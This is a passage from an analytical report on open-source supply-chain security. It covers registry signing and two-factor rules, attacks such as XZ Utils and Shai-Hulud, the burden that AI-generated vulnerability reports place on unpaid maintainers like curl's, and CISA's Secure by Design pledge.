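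| Registry | Position on signing | Items signed | Signatures that were valid | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required since 2005 | 94.1% | 68.5% | 64% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | Optional, played down from 2018, withdrawn in 2023 | 1.2% | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | None | 0.1% | 20.2% | 0.01% |

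The last column is the product of the two before it. An "item" is a file on Maven Central and PyPI, an image version on Docker Hub, and a single code change on Hugging Face. Maven Central falls short of 100 percent because it waives its signing rule for some packages it takes in from other Java registries. In 2023 alone, maintainers signed 97.1 percent of files on Maven Central and at most 1 percent of items on each of the other three.

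The rule produced signatures, but nearly a third failed verification. Almost all the failures involved the public key that a user needs to verify a signature. For example, the maintainer had let the key expire or had never put it where others could find it.

The validity figures are somewhat strict, because Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as invalid if its key had since expired. Of the Maven Central files with expired keys, maintainers had signed only 16.8 percent after the expiry date. Counting the rest as valid would raise Maven Central's share of valid signatures from 68.5 to about 88 percent, and the same correction would raise PyPI's from 50.2 to about 64 percent.

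Docker Hub's perfect score is partly a result of how its signing tool works. The tool creates and stores the keys and won't upload a bad signature, so every signature there is valid. That is still an achievement, since maintainers on the other registries made so many signing errors. But the tool's availability led very few maintainers to sign.

### Policy changes, attacks and first signatures

Schorlemmer and colleagues also compared signing rates in the six months before and after particular events. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about each image. Its signing rate rose from early 2020, while the other registries showed no significant change.

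Both results are weaker than the gap between registries. PyPI's signing rate was already declining, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a policy change from an existing trend. Docker Hub's rate also shifted slightly around PyPI's 2018 change, which did not involve Docker Hub. The rise on Docker Hub did not last, and by 2023 maintainers there signed only 1 percent of images.

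News of attacks had no visible effect on signing rates. A breach of Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but the signing rate there barely changed. Rates also did not change noticeably after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020. Schorlemmer and colleagues used a strict threshold for significance, and three of the six comparisons around these two events would have passed the looser threshold that many studies use, so the attacks may have had a small effect.

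Maintainers who had signed a package once often went on signing it. On Docker Hub, the chance that an image was signed was 2.5 percent overall and 88.3 percent if an earlier version had a signature. On PyPI, the figures were 1.25 and 42.6 percent. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the hard part. They may be right, but the people who sign once probably also care most about signing, and they might have continued however hard the first time was.

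### Would Java developers have signed anyway?

The comparison between registries depends on maintainers behaving alike wherever they publish. If they do, the rule explains the gap between 94.1 percent on Maven Central and 1.2 percent on PyPI. If Java developers are more careful, or more of them work for companies with staff who handle releases, they might have signed many packages without a rule, and the comparison would overstate its effect.

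Schorlemmer and colleagues assume that publishers on different registries have similar security habits, citing earlier research that found this for npm and PyPI. They are less sure about Hugging Face, where many publishers are researchers with little reason to follow secure engineering practice. None of their main results depends on Hugging Face, but it is the only one of the four registries they studied that hosts mainly AI models and could set a rule for them.

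Maven Central is a better test because it requires signatures but makes SBOMs optional. Its publishers signed 97.1 percent of files in 2023 but supplied an SBOM with only 1.9 percent of releases in 2024. These are largely the same publishers, so unusual diligence among Java developers can't explain the high signing rate. SBOMs are newer and fewer users ask for them, which explains part of the difference but hardly all of it.

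The data also leave out people who went elsewhere rather than follow the rule, which can make it look more successful than it was. Maven Central still had about 500,000 packages, compared with 623,000 on PyPI, so the rule can't have driven away most Java developers.

### Two-factor login before and after the rules

npm first offered two-factor login in October 2017. At the end of 2019 only 9.27 percent of maintainers were using it, according to Adam Baldwin, in *npm Security 2019 in Review*. Baldwin, who was in charge of security at npm, listed the share who should be using it as 100.

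A direct request worked better in at least one case. In July 2019 Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to support their packages, asked them to confirm that they had two-factor login on their registry accounts. Within two weeks 46 percent reported that they did, according to *The current state of two-factor authentication across package managers* (Zaharia, 2019). These maintainers had a business relationship with Tidelift and reported on themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how strangers would respond to the same request. Some had probably turned it on long before Tidelift asked.

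In 2021 attackers took over the npm packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc. GitHub noted that some accounts taken over in such attacks did not use two-factor login and announced that it would start requiring it. Other registries did the same over the next two years.

| Date | Registry | Who had to use two-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the 100 packages that most others depend on |
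| March 2022 | NuGet (Microsoft's .NET) | New accounts, with existing ones to follow over two months |
| May 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the top 500 packages |
| August 2022 | RubyGems (Ruby) | Owners of packages with over 180 million downloads |
| January 2024 | PyPI | Everyone |

npm's plan, which GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) sets out, also included a last group: maintainers of any package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

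GitHub ran a separate two-factor login programme for people who contribute code on its own site, and in April 2024 it reported that 95 percent of the users it had targeted through 2023 had enrolled. That is about ten times npm's 9.27 percent, but npm's figure covers every maintainer, while GitHub's covers groups it picked on a different site, where two-factor login was already fairly familiar by then. Nobody seems to have published figures for the same group before and after a requirement. Still, the difference is too large for the choice of group to explain much of it.

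PyPI requires users to have either app codes or security keys. By the end of 2025, just over 52 percent of active users had a form that resists phishing, although PyPI did not require one (PyPI, 2025). In 2022, PyPI gave 4,000 security keys to maintainers of its top projects.

Of 25 large registries in August 2026, only PyPI and NuGet required two-factor login for every account. Eight more required it for some publishers, either through their own rules or through GitHub's programme. Twelve had no requirement, although one of them, the PHP registry Packagist, had announced plans for one. The other three (CRAN, the Go module proxy and the Swift Package Index) have no publisher accounts to protect. Maven Central, also among the twelve, requires a signature for every file but offers no second factor on its own login. PyPI, by contrast, has dropped the old kind of signature.

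### A better tool without a rule

Trusted publishing is a fairer test of voluntary adoption because no large registry requires it. PyPI was the first to offer it, in April 2023. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects (about one in twenty) used it, and they accounted for over 20 percent of that year's uploads.

Python projects that use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub Action produce attestations by default, according to the signing project Sigstore. In 2025, 17 percent of PyPI uploads had an attestation. Under the old system, in which maintainers managed their own keys, they signed only 1.2 percent of files. Both systems were optional, but the share signed was about fourteen times as high with automatic signing. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different years and the older one leaves out packages with fewer than five versions.

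Counting packages instead of uploads gives much lower numbers. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) sampled npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry) and found a signed build record or its equivalent on the latest version of 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted only npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and found such records on 51.4 percent of popular packages and 25.9 percent of randomly chosen ones. The higher figures are a better guide to what active maintainers do, because registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years.

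Voluntary tools may first reach the projects that need them least, because the adopters seem to have been careful already. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source code and compared the results with the published files. Packages with build records matched more often, but most of that advantage remained when the researchers ignored the records and searched for the right source code as they would for any other package. On PyPI, the match rate for projects with records was 39.9 percentage points higher even when the records weren't used, and using them added 3.6 points.

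Some careful projects had good reasons to wait. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, advised in late 2025 that trusted publishing on npm was not ready for critical projects. Maintainers had to set it up for each package, and some look after hundreds. Old tokens could also still publish after the switch, so switching would not have stopped the recent attacks.

GitHub has since removed some of these obstacles. A February 2026 update let maintainers configure many packages at once, and in September GitHub announced that a package could have more than one trusted workflow (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Until then, some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for releases that the single workflow couldn't handle. This suggests that part of the low adoption came from the tool's limits rather than from maintainers' unwillingness.

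### Attacks that got past the rules

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It stole tokens and other secrets from the machines that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of more packages. GitHub removed over 500 packages. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, GitHub explained that it had meant to let trusted publishing, which it had introduced on npm less than two months earlier, "grow organically" but that attackers were not waiting. The plan would allow only three ways to publish: by hand with two-factor login, with tokens that expire after seven days, or through trusted publishing.

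The changes came slowly, and attackers kept using tokens in the meantime. According to the security vendor Akeyless, attackers in the later Mini Shai-Hulud attack used one stolen token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes.

Axios was already using trusted publishing when it was attacked. Datadog Security Labs notes that the previous release came from the project's own workflow, but the account could still publish directly, and the attacker did so. Projects can set npm to refuse tokens. Santos-Grueiro tested that setting by replaying 12 credential thefts from 2018 to 2026, which had led to 41 malicious releases. It would have stopped all 20 releases made with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 made from a stolen account.

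Other attackers took over the build workflow. On May 11, 2026, one published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools, in six minutes. All had valid attestations, according to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*. The attestations were accurate because the project's own workflow had published the malware. Attackers did much the same to Red Hat packages in June, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports another case in November.

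Attackers still rarely publish malicious npm versions through a project's trusted publisher. They did so for 119 of the 4,229 versions (under 3 percent) in Santos-Grueiro's census, which runs from April 2023 to September 2026. That share could grow as more projects adopt trusted publishing and npm restricts tokens.

### Delays and stricter defaults

Users can also protect themselves by waiting to install new releases. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. This also delays genuine fixes by a day, but many projects take months to install a fix anyway.

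Checking the publishing evidence worked less well. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. It caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding their own evidence. It also blocked a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for the semver package. Santos-Grueiro found 994 projects that had made an exception for that release.

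On npm, GitHub now relies more on defaults and restrictions than on new options. InfoQ (2026) reports that the most important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address. This might have stopped the axios attacker, who changed the address first, but future attackers can avoid the restriction by not changing it. Since July 31, 2026, tokens that skip two-factor login can no longer change account settings or add maintainers.

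According to Akeyless, those tokens will also lose the right to publish directly by January 2027. They will only be able to put a release in a holding area until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Trusted workflows will still be able to publish without approval, so attackers could still use the route they used against TanStack unless a project chooses to hold those releases too. Doing so adds a manual step to every release for maintainers who are often short of time.

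## Can unpaid maintainers meet the security needs of their users?

Unpaid maintainers can often deal with one urgent flaw, as the Log4j volunteers did, but most don't have time for a steady stream of reports. Checking a report takes a team 1.5 to 12 hours, and AI tools have made reports far more common since early 2026. Paying maintainers would give them some of that time, but the evidence that payment makes software safer is weak.

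### The work behind one report

Stenberg's curl project publishes an unusual amount of detail about its security work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes what the project's seven-member security team did at each stage of coordinated disclosure.

1. Someone answered the reporter, on average within an hour.
2. Several members checked the claim, which took from a few hours to several days. They dismissed most reports at this point.
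3. If the flaw was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch.
4. They added the fix to the public code. For minor flaws they did this early and didn't mention security. For serious ones they waited until about 48 hours before the release.
5. They wrote an advisory that named the affected versions, the code change that had introduced the flaw and the one that repaired it.
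6. About a week before the release, they privately warned the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day they published the advisory and the original report.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Most of the reports he had in mind were worthless and went no further than step 2.

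A real flaw takes more time to handle. In slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg said that assessing an issue takes "hours to days" and that the fix is usually quick. A reasonable guess for a confirmed flaw is one to three working days, shared among several people and including the advisory and release.

Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that some of his teammates might have only three hours a week for it. One difficult report could use up all of a teammate's time for the week, and eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote.

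### How many maintainers are paid?

Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* describes what seems to be the newest survey of maintainers' pay, which more than 400 maintainers answered in mid-2024. Tidelift sells companies support for open-source packages and pays maintainers to help provide it, so it benefits when people conclude that volunteers need money.

- **Pay:** 44 percent were unpaid and wanted to be paid, and another 16 percent were unpaid and weren't asking for money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About 12 percent could live off the work.
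- **Time:** Security took 11 percent of their time on average, as reported in *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*.
- **Quitting:** 22 percent had already quit maintenance work and 38 percent were considering it, according to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*.

A maintainer who works on a project for ten hours a week and spends 11 percent of that time on security has 66 minutes a week for it, which is less than the lowest estimate of the time needed to handle one curl security report.

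The survey sample is skewed because Tidelift was paying 19 percent of the respondents, a far larger share than it could be paying among maintainers in general. The true share of unpaid maintainers is therefore probably above 60 percent. People who had left open source altogether are also unlikely to have answered. In the 2023 edition, which Tidelift summarised for the US government, the unpaid share was also 60 percent, and 44 percent of maintainers worked alone, with nobody to share the checking.

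People who contribute only occasionally tend to overlook how much security work falls on maintainers. Hendrick and Ramaswami (2023), in *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security*, analysed a Linux Foundation survey from March 2022. Among maintainers and other core contributors, 30 percent named maintainers as the people mainly responsible for putting security into practice, compared with 8 percent of less involved contributors. The less involved contributors were more likely to name developers or a security team, and many volunteer projects have no security team.

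### Heartbleed: a willing project without money

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts web traffic. In 2012 its developers released a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

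OpenSSL's developers released a fix for Heartbleed on April 7, 2014, the day the flaw became public. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. The web survey company Netcraft estimated that about 17 percent of secure web servers were open to the attack.

Steve Marquess, who handled the business side of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote that month that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contract work, but only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Marquess thought it needed at least half a dozen.

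OpenSSL's developers were clearly willing to do the work but lacked the resources. They had maintained the library for years and fixed Heartbleed promptly. It's less clear that money would have prevented the flaw, because the mistake was small and one of the developers had reviewed the code before accepting it. Many wealthy companies also used OpenSSL, and none spotted the flaw for two years.

After the disaster, the Linux Foundation persuaded large companies to contribute money. In a 2026 post called *The pressure*, Stenberg admitted he was jealous of other projects that had shipped a terrible bug and then received the funds to hire staff.

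### XZ Utils: an attacker who offered to help

XZ Utils, a set of free tools for compressing files, comes with most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful patches. The following year, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to take on another maintainer. Investigators later concluded that the attackers behind Jia Tan probably ran those accounts too.

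Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and he reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let the attackers run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on March 29. The backdoor had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, so few servers were exposed.

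Collin wanted to keep the project going but lacked time, good health and a trustworthy colleague. The attackers succeeded by offering the help he needed, much as the attackers on event-stream had in 2018.

The incident also made outside help harder to accept. About two thirds of the maintainers in Tidelift's survey trusted contributors less afterwards. That is a sensible reaction, but vetting every new helper more closely will leave maintainers with even less time.

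### libxml2: a maintainer who stopped

Programs use libxml2 to read XML, a common format for structured data. Its only maintainer in 2025 was a volunteer, Nick Wellnhofer. In June he announced that he would make reported flaws public at once instead of keeping them secret until a fix was ready, and would fix them when he had time, like any other bug. He was spending "several hours each week" on security reports, often of doubtful severity, according to Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports*.

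LWN, a news site about Linux, describes a security report that frustrated Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2. A researcher at the security company Positive Technologies had found a flaw in libxml2 but did not use the library and sent no patch. Wellnhofer was expected to spend hours fixing the flaw, writing to the researcher and preparing a release, with no benefit to himself. The company would get a CVE to advertise.

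Users of libxml2 contributed very little. Momjian (2025) raised the matter with fellow developers of the PostgreSQL database in *libxml2 author overwhelmed with security requests*, and one of them looked up donations to libxml2 and found a regular payment of $50 a month.

Wellnhofer had also just given up a companion library, libxslt, leaving it without a maintainer. Security reports with disclosure deadlines continued to arrive. The forum thread *Security issues in libxslt* lists three, with deadlines in July and August, and includes a request for someone to take over the library.

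In September Wellnhofer said he would leave libxml2 too. The project then carried a notice that it had known security problems and that "It is foolish to use this software to process untrusted data", according to Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*. By late December two new developers had taken over, Hackaday's *libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (2025) reported.

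Wellnhofer lost the means to meet his users' security needs before he lost the will. He knew the code well enough to fix the flaws and had done so without pay for years. In June he stopped keeping flaws secret on the reporters' schedule. That secrecy mattered most to companies that had the money to help him but didn't.

### From invented flaws to real ones

AI first made security reports worse and then better, and both changes gave maintainers more work. The curl project has documented both stages.

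| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not given |

About a fifth of the reports curl received in 2025 were what Stenberg called AI slop, unchecked text from a chatbot. One described a crash in a function that did not exist and included an invented log as evidence. Until then, curl's bug bounty had worked well. Since 2019 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws, an average of a little over $1,100 each. But the bounty now also attracted people who hoped to make money by submitting chatbot output, and curl ended it on January 31, 2026.

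Ending the bounty didn't reduce the number of reports for long. From March, nearly all of them involved AI and most were accurate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Maintainers of at least 27 other projects, including git, Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. He asked for replies on social media, so the replies don't show how common the trend is.

Accurate reports take more work than false ones because the team can't dismiss them after a few minutes. Even at the minimum of 1.5 hours each, ten reports a day would take 105 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs, not counting the time to write advisories. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

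The results are still useful. The October release of curl fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and another 18 were awaiting the next release by mid-November, according to Stenberg's weekly emails of October 16 and November 14. Nearly all were minor. In the five years to September 2025, the team rated only two of about 80 confirmed vulnerabilities above medium severity, although Anthropic has since found a high-severity one.

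Some projects still receive slop. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of submitted code changes are low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of those large projects ranked burnout as their main worry. However, the question combined bad code with AI-written code, which is often good, so the figures can't show how much of the submitted code is worthless.

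### What the finders contribute

People and companies that find flaws with AI mostly leave maintainers to fix them. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source code for flaws, is one of the better cases because projects ask to join. On November 5, 2026, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Each had a report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch.

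*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the team found that five of the reports described vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The patch suggested for the last of these three would have created the flaw the report warned about. Some of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven bugs were still unresolved two weeks later.

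Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He has welcomed the help but is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial. Similarly, when Anthropic scanned curl earlier, its Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one, of low severity.

Finders can do more of the sorting themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saved the maintainers much of the reading, but each project still received an average of 16.5 reports, which would take 25 to 200 hours to assess at curl's rates.

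Sorting matters because checking findings costs more than producing them. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security has products to sell, and a better scanner would produce fewer findings, but even if the review were ten times cheaper, it would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

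AI also does some of the maintainers' work. In the Linux Foundation's survey, three in four maintainers used it to help vet submissions. At curl, scans with several AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year. Stenberg finds that AI reviewers often catch mistakes after human reviewers have no more objections, though he considers human reviews better overall.

### Doing less

Maintainers who can't add hours have started to limit the work. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the team felt relief within days and went back to work it had neglected. A critic in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* objected that announcing the pause two weeks ahead told attackers when curl would go unpatched. When the month ended, Stenberg knew of no resulting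 attack but said it was too early to tell.

On October 26 curl went further and stopped handling low- and medium-severity flaws in private, so reporters must now post them publicly. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that outsiders will help to assess and fix them, and accepts that attackers will have a little longer to use them. Wellnhofer had made much the same change 16 months earlier, but for flaws of every severity. His project had one volunteer, whereas curl has paid staff and support customers, so having some income doesn't fully protect a project from the flood of reports.

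Other teams are shrinking or stopping work. Daniel Gustafsson left curl's security team in October. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027. If nobody replaces them, curl may drop support for Mbed TLS.

### Does paying maintainers make software safer?

Tidelift offers the most direct evidence. *Using maintainer-verified standards to improve open source software supply chain security* (Nottingham, 2022) describes how Tidelift pays maintainers to use two-factor login, publish a plan for handling flaw reports and fix known flaws in every version they still support. From June 2022 it also paid a group of them to raise their packages' scores on the OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Tidelift reported that these packages then scored higher than they had in September 2021, and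 higher than similar packages.

Tidelift's results show that maintainers will do specified tasks for money, including tasks that many maintainers skip when they are optional. The results are weak evidence that users became safer, because Tidelift paid for the scores it then measured, and maintainers who sign up with Tidelift may already be more diligent than their peers.

The Scorecard also measures security practices, not flaws. In October 2026 curl scored 9.0, up from 6.2 four years earlier, in the same week that it published 24 vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities don't prove that curl is unsafe, since people were searching much harder than before. Neither the score nor the vulnerability count would be a good test of whether funding works.

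In Tidelift's 2024 survey, paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely to follow key security practices, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. The survey did not adjust for differences between projects. Companies tend to pay for important projects, which probably have more contributors and better habits, so some of the difference would exist without the pay.

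Two other funders could supply better evidence. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, distributes money from large technology companies, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency spends public money on open-source software. Neither seems to have published a comparison of the projects it funded with similar ones it did not. To make a convincing comparison, a funder with more good applicants than it can afford could choose among them by lottery, then track how quickly the winners and losers fix reported flaws over the next two years.

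Until someone does that, the best argument for paying maintainers is that volunteers have too few hours. If curl has 105 hours of checking to do each week and its volunteers have three hours each, goodwill will not close the gap, but three salaries might. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argued for funding after many websites went down in October during an emergency over PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70 percent of sites.

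Funding takes time to help, though. Stenberg wrote in May that it was already a little late for short-term help. New staff have to learn the code, and existing maintainers have to decide whether to trust them, which is a serious question after the XZ Utils backdoor.

### What do volunteers owe their users?

Depierre holds that unpaid maintainers owe their users nothing, and the usual licences support this view. The moral argument for it is that free code is a gift. If duties grew with the number of users, people would take on heavy obligations they never agreed to, simply because their gift turned out to be useful. The practical argument is that volunteers can quit, so pressing them harder may leave users with no maintainer, as happened for a while with libxml2.

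Stenberg agrees that the law does not oblige him to fix anything, but in *ignore the slop* (2026) he calls ignoring real flaws a disservice to curl's users, or even a betrayal. He also gives the practical reasons that it would damage the project's reputation and that some of its members sell support that includes secure releases. His moral argument is strongest for people who never chose the software. A company can read the licence and decide to take the risk, but someone who buys a phone or a car doesn't know that curl is in it.

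However, a strong sense of duty can harm the people who feel it. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* summarises a report that lists "hyper-responsibility" and difficulty getting paid among six causes of burnout in open-source developers.

It seems fair to both sides to expect maintainers of widely used projects to be honest about the state of the code and to say when they are leaving, which takes little effort. Wellnhofer did both. He announced his departure months ahead and promised to fix new breakages in the latest version until the end of the year. It is much harder to justify expecting maintainers to fix every flaw on a schedule set by people who pay them nothing.

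The companies that profit from the code are better able to meet the remaining security needs, but so far few have volunteered. During the July pause, the curl project promised to keep helping its paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though some may not have known that their products contain curl.

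## Do companies keep the security pledges they make?

Some companies made real improvements after signing a security pledge, but nobody seems to have counted how many signers kept their promises. Companies have fewer excuses than the volunteers who maintain curl or libxml2, because they have paid staff and paying customers. In 2022, after Log4Shell, six large companies promised money for open-source security. Since 2024, hundreds of companies have signed a broader pledge written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

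### Seven goals and one year

CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge on May 8, 2024, with 68 companies, according to its announcement. The pledge covers software and cloud services for businesses, but not consumer products or physical devices. Signers promise a "good-faith effort" over the following year towards seven goals described in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*.

| Goal | What signers work towards | Who could check |
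|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | More customers use it | Mostly the company, which has the usage data |
| Default passwords | Fewer products ship with one password for everybody | Customers, product by product |
| Classes of flaw | Fewer flaws of at least one type, which the company picks | Outsiders, in part, from CVE records |
| Security patches | More customers install them | Mostly the company |
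| Disclosure policy | Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of legal action | Anyone |
| CVE records | Issue them promptly, and name the type of flaw and the affected product in every one | Anyone, except for promptness |
| Evidence of intrusions | Give customers logs that help them detect a break-in | Customers |

Under CISA's pledge, signers that make measurable progress on a goal should document it publicly within a year. CISA only encourages the others to explain what they tried. Each company also chooses how to measure its progress and which products to start with.

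A company that raises the share of its customers using multi-factor login from 20 to 21 percent and writes a blog post about it has arguably met a pledge to increase that share. If another company raises the share from 20 to 60 percent but publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that did nothing.

A company that already met a goal when it signed could satisfy the pledge on that goal by describing how it did so. That is fair to careful companies, but it means a signer can keep the whole pledge without changing anything. Some signers had a head start because security is their business. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists Black Duck and Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting flaws.

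The loose wording was a compromise. CISA first wanted firmer commitments, but companies resisted because they thought the agency was trying, in effect, to regulate software security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The compromise probably made it easier to recruit signers. The pledge had 248 signers after six months and about 300 by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bright Defense, which sells security assessments to companies that buy software, put the number at 367 in July 2026 in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

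### What the signers published

Jack Cable, who helped lead the programme, counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports at the six-month mark, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. That is at most about 6 percent of the 248 signers, though all of them had at least half of their year left. Cable said the reports exceeded expectations and praised their use of specific statistics.

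Several of the clearest changes were new rules for customers. Fortinet, which makes network security products, began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. Amazon Web Services widened its multi-factor login requirements. Snowflake, a cloud data company, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. These companies signed a voluntary pledge and then carried it out by setting mandatory rules of their own, much as npm and PyPI required two-factor login when optional use spread too slowly.

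We can't tell how much of this the pledge caused, because the companies may have planned the changes anyway. Cable himself claimed only that the pledge let companies make incremental improvements faster than before.

Some companies reported effort instead of results. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on high-priority security work for 11 months. That figure doesn't measure how many fewer flaws reached customers. Sophos, a security company, was more candid in July 2025, saying it had made progress on the goals but had not fully achieved all of them.

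By June 2025, the pledge year had ended for the first 68 signers. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page then listed ten companies, so at most 15 percent of those signers had a report there. The true share that reported progress is higher because CISA's list was incomplete. According to Bright Defense, Okta and Sophos had described their progress to The Record in 2024, but neither was listed.

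The gaps in the list weaken CISA's main way of holding signers to their pledges. Cable told The Record that CISA would not remove companies that failed to follow through, because customers should be able to see which companies had followed through. But if companies that did report are missing from the page, a customer can't conclude that a missing company published nothing.

### The missing count

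Cable also had a better plan, in which a civil-society organisation would judge the signers' progress so that CISA would not be both "the convener and the arbiter". CISA would also publish its own data on CVE records and disclosure policies, the two goals that outsiders can most easily check. Neither assessment seems to have appeared. In January 2026 the pledge page still included the statement that CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

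By then the programme's leaders had left. Cable left in January 2025. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the other two leaders, announced their departures on April 21, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. The first 68 signers were due to finish their year under the pledge 17 days later.

The politics had also changed. In March 2025 BSA, a trade group for large software companies, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not mention the pledge. After the departures, CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but its approach would "evolve". One person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge but give it too few resources.

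That prediction seems close to what happened. CISA kept the pledge open to new signers, but the pledge's seven goals were unchanged in January 2026, although Cable had planned to add demands in the second year. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) reported an industry source's complaint that staff cuts at CISA had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

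In an August 2026 review, CISA repeated the argument behind the pledge, that software makers should eliminate whole types of flaw (Zorz 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). The review found that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack belong to types that have ranked among the 25 worst nearly every year since 2019. The figure covers all software makers, so it doesn't show whether signers do better than others.

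Lord and Zabierek may yet supply some of the missing evidence. On November 9, 2026, they launched a nonprofit that will try to measure the state of software security (Zabierek and Lord 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*). They were still seeking donations and partners. If they assess the pledge, they will be judging a programme they used to run.

Researchers could use public CVE records to compare companies that signed the pledge with similar companies that never did. They could check how often each group's records named the type of flaw before and after May 2024. If the signers improved more, the pledge might explain part of the difference. This would measure only how complete the records were, not whether the products had fewer flaws.

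### The money promised after Log4Shell

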